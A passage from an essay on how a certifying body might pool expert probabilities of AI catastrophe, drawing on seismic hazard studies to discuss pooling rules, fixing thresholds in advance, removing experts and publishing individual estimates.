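| Seismic committee | Equal weights if conditions are met; otherwise judgement | Left to regulators | Unsupported outliers may get less weight |
| Scher and colleagues | None in the main text | Rejects 10%; sets no limit for approval | No procedure in the main text |
| Compton constant | None | None | No procedure |
| Confidence in safety cases | Delphi exercise among language models | Left to decision-makers | Developers investigate objections |

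None of the AI proposals specifies how a certifying body should handle the panel in the worked example. Safety cases come closest, because they would show which claim the fifth expert rejects, but the body would still have to decide how likely that expert is to be right.

### Fixing the rule before anyone sees the estimates

When the Department of Energy's reviewers argued about Expert 5, they already knew that including him would raise the peak acceleration by 25–40%. At that stage, an argument about method is hard to separate from one about the result. An official who had seen the estimates from the panel in the worked example could choose the median to get 1%, the geometric pool to get 2.05% or the linear pool to get 13.32%, and could give a respectable reason for any of them. The official could also approve the system under the geometric pool by raising the threshold from 2% to 2.1%.

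If the body fixes the rule and the threshold in advance, officials can't choose them to suit the applicant. But experts who know the rule can adjust their answers to it. On a panel of five, an expert who wants to stop a certificate can raise the combined probability far more by exaggerating under the linear pool than under the median.

A rule fixed in advance may also be unsuitable. Budnitz and colleagues criticise earlier studies for committing to equal weights before the experts met. They consider equal weights appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, depend on one another's data and models to the same extent, and fairly represent the profession. Nobody can check all these conditions before the discussion, which might reveal, for example, that the four optimists in the worked example had relied on a single paper.

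The committee wants the grounds for removing an expert settled in advance. It quotes the criteria from a study of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Experts in that study could face removal if they refused to weigh theories against the data, failed to do the work or were hostile to colleagues. An extreme estimate wasn't a reason for removal. However, the criteria also treated championing one theory to the exclusion of all others as a sign that an expert wasn't weighing the evidence. This could lead to the removal of a pessimist or optimist who had considered the other theories and found them unconvincing.

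A certifying body could combine the two approaches by fixing the question, the threshold and a default pooling rule before asking for probabilities. It could also list the reasons that would justify departing from the default, such as proof that several experts had relied on the same flawed test. A separate group could then judge whether any of those reasons applied without seeing the probabilities, although an expert's argument would often reveal which side they were on. If the body departed from the default, it should publish the results under both the default rule and the one it used instead.

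### Publishing every estimate or one figure

Analysts could measure Expert 5's influence by recalculating Livermore's results without him. With only the mean curve, they would have known that the two studies disagreed but not how much of the disagreement was due to him. When a study's leader sets the final curve by judgement, Budnitz and colleagues want the individual curves and arguments reported too, so that others can assess the result.

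If the certifying body published every expert's estimate, outsiders could apply a different pooling rule or threshold to them. They could also use the published record to check the experts' nearer-term predictions. But campaigners and developers would each quote the estimate that suited them, and experts might face pressure from employers or the public.

The seismic documents reduce that pressure by identifying experts by number instead of name. Readers can follow Expert 5's model through the calculations without learning who he was. This might work less well for AI, where the field is small and colleagues could recognise a distinctive argument. If some of the evidence is a trade secret or could help an attacker, the body could publish the probability with a summary of the reasons.

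The body still needs a single figure if its rule compares a pooled probability with a threshold. But if it refused a certificate and published only the pooled 2.05%, the refusal would look like a narrow decision by experts who roughly agreed. Publishing all five probabilities would show that three of the experts would have issued the certificate, while another thought catastrophe more likely than not.
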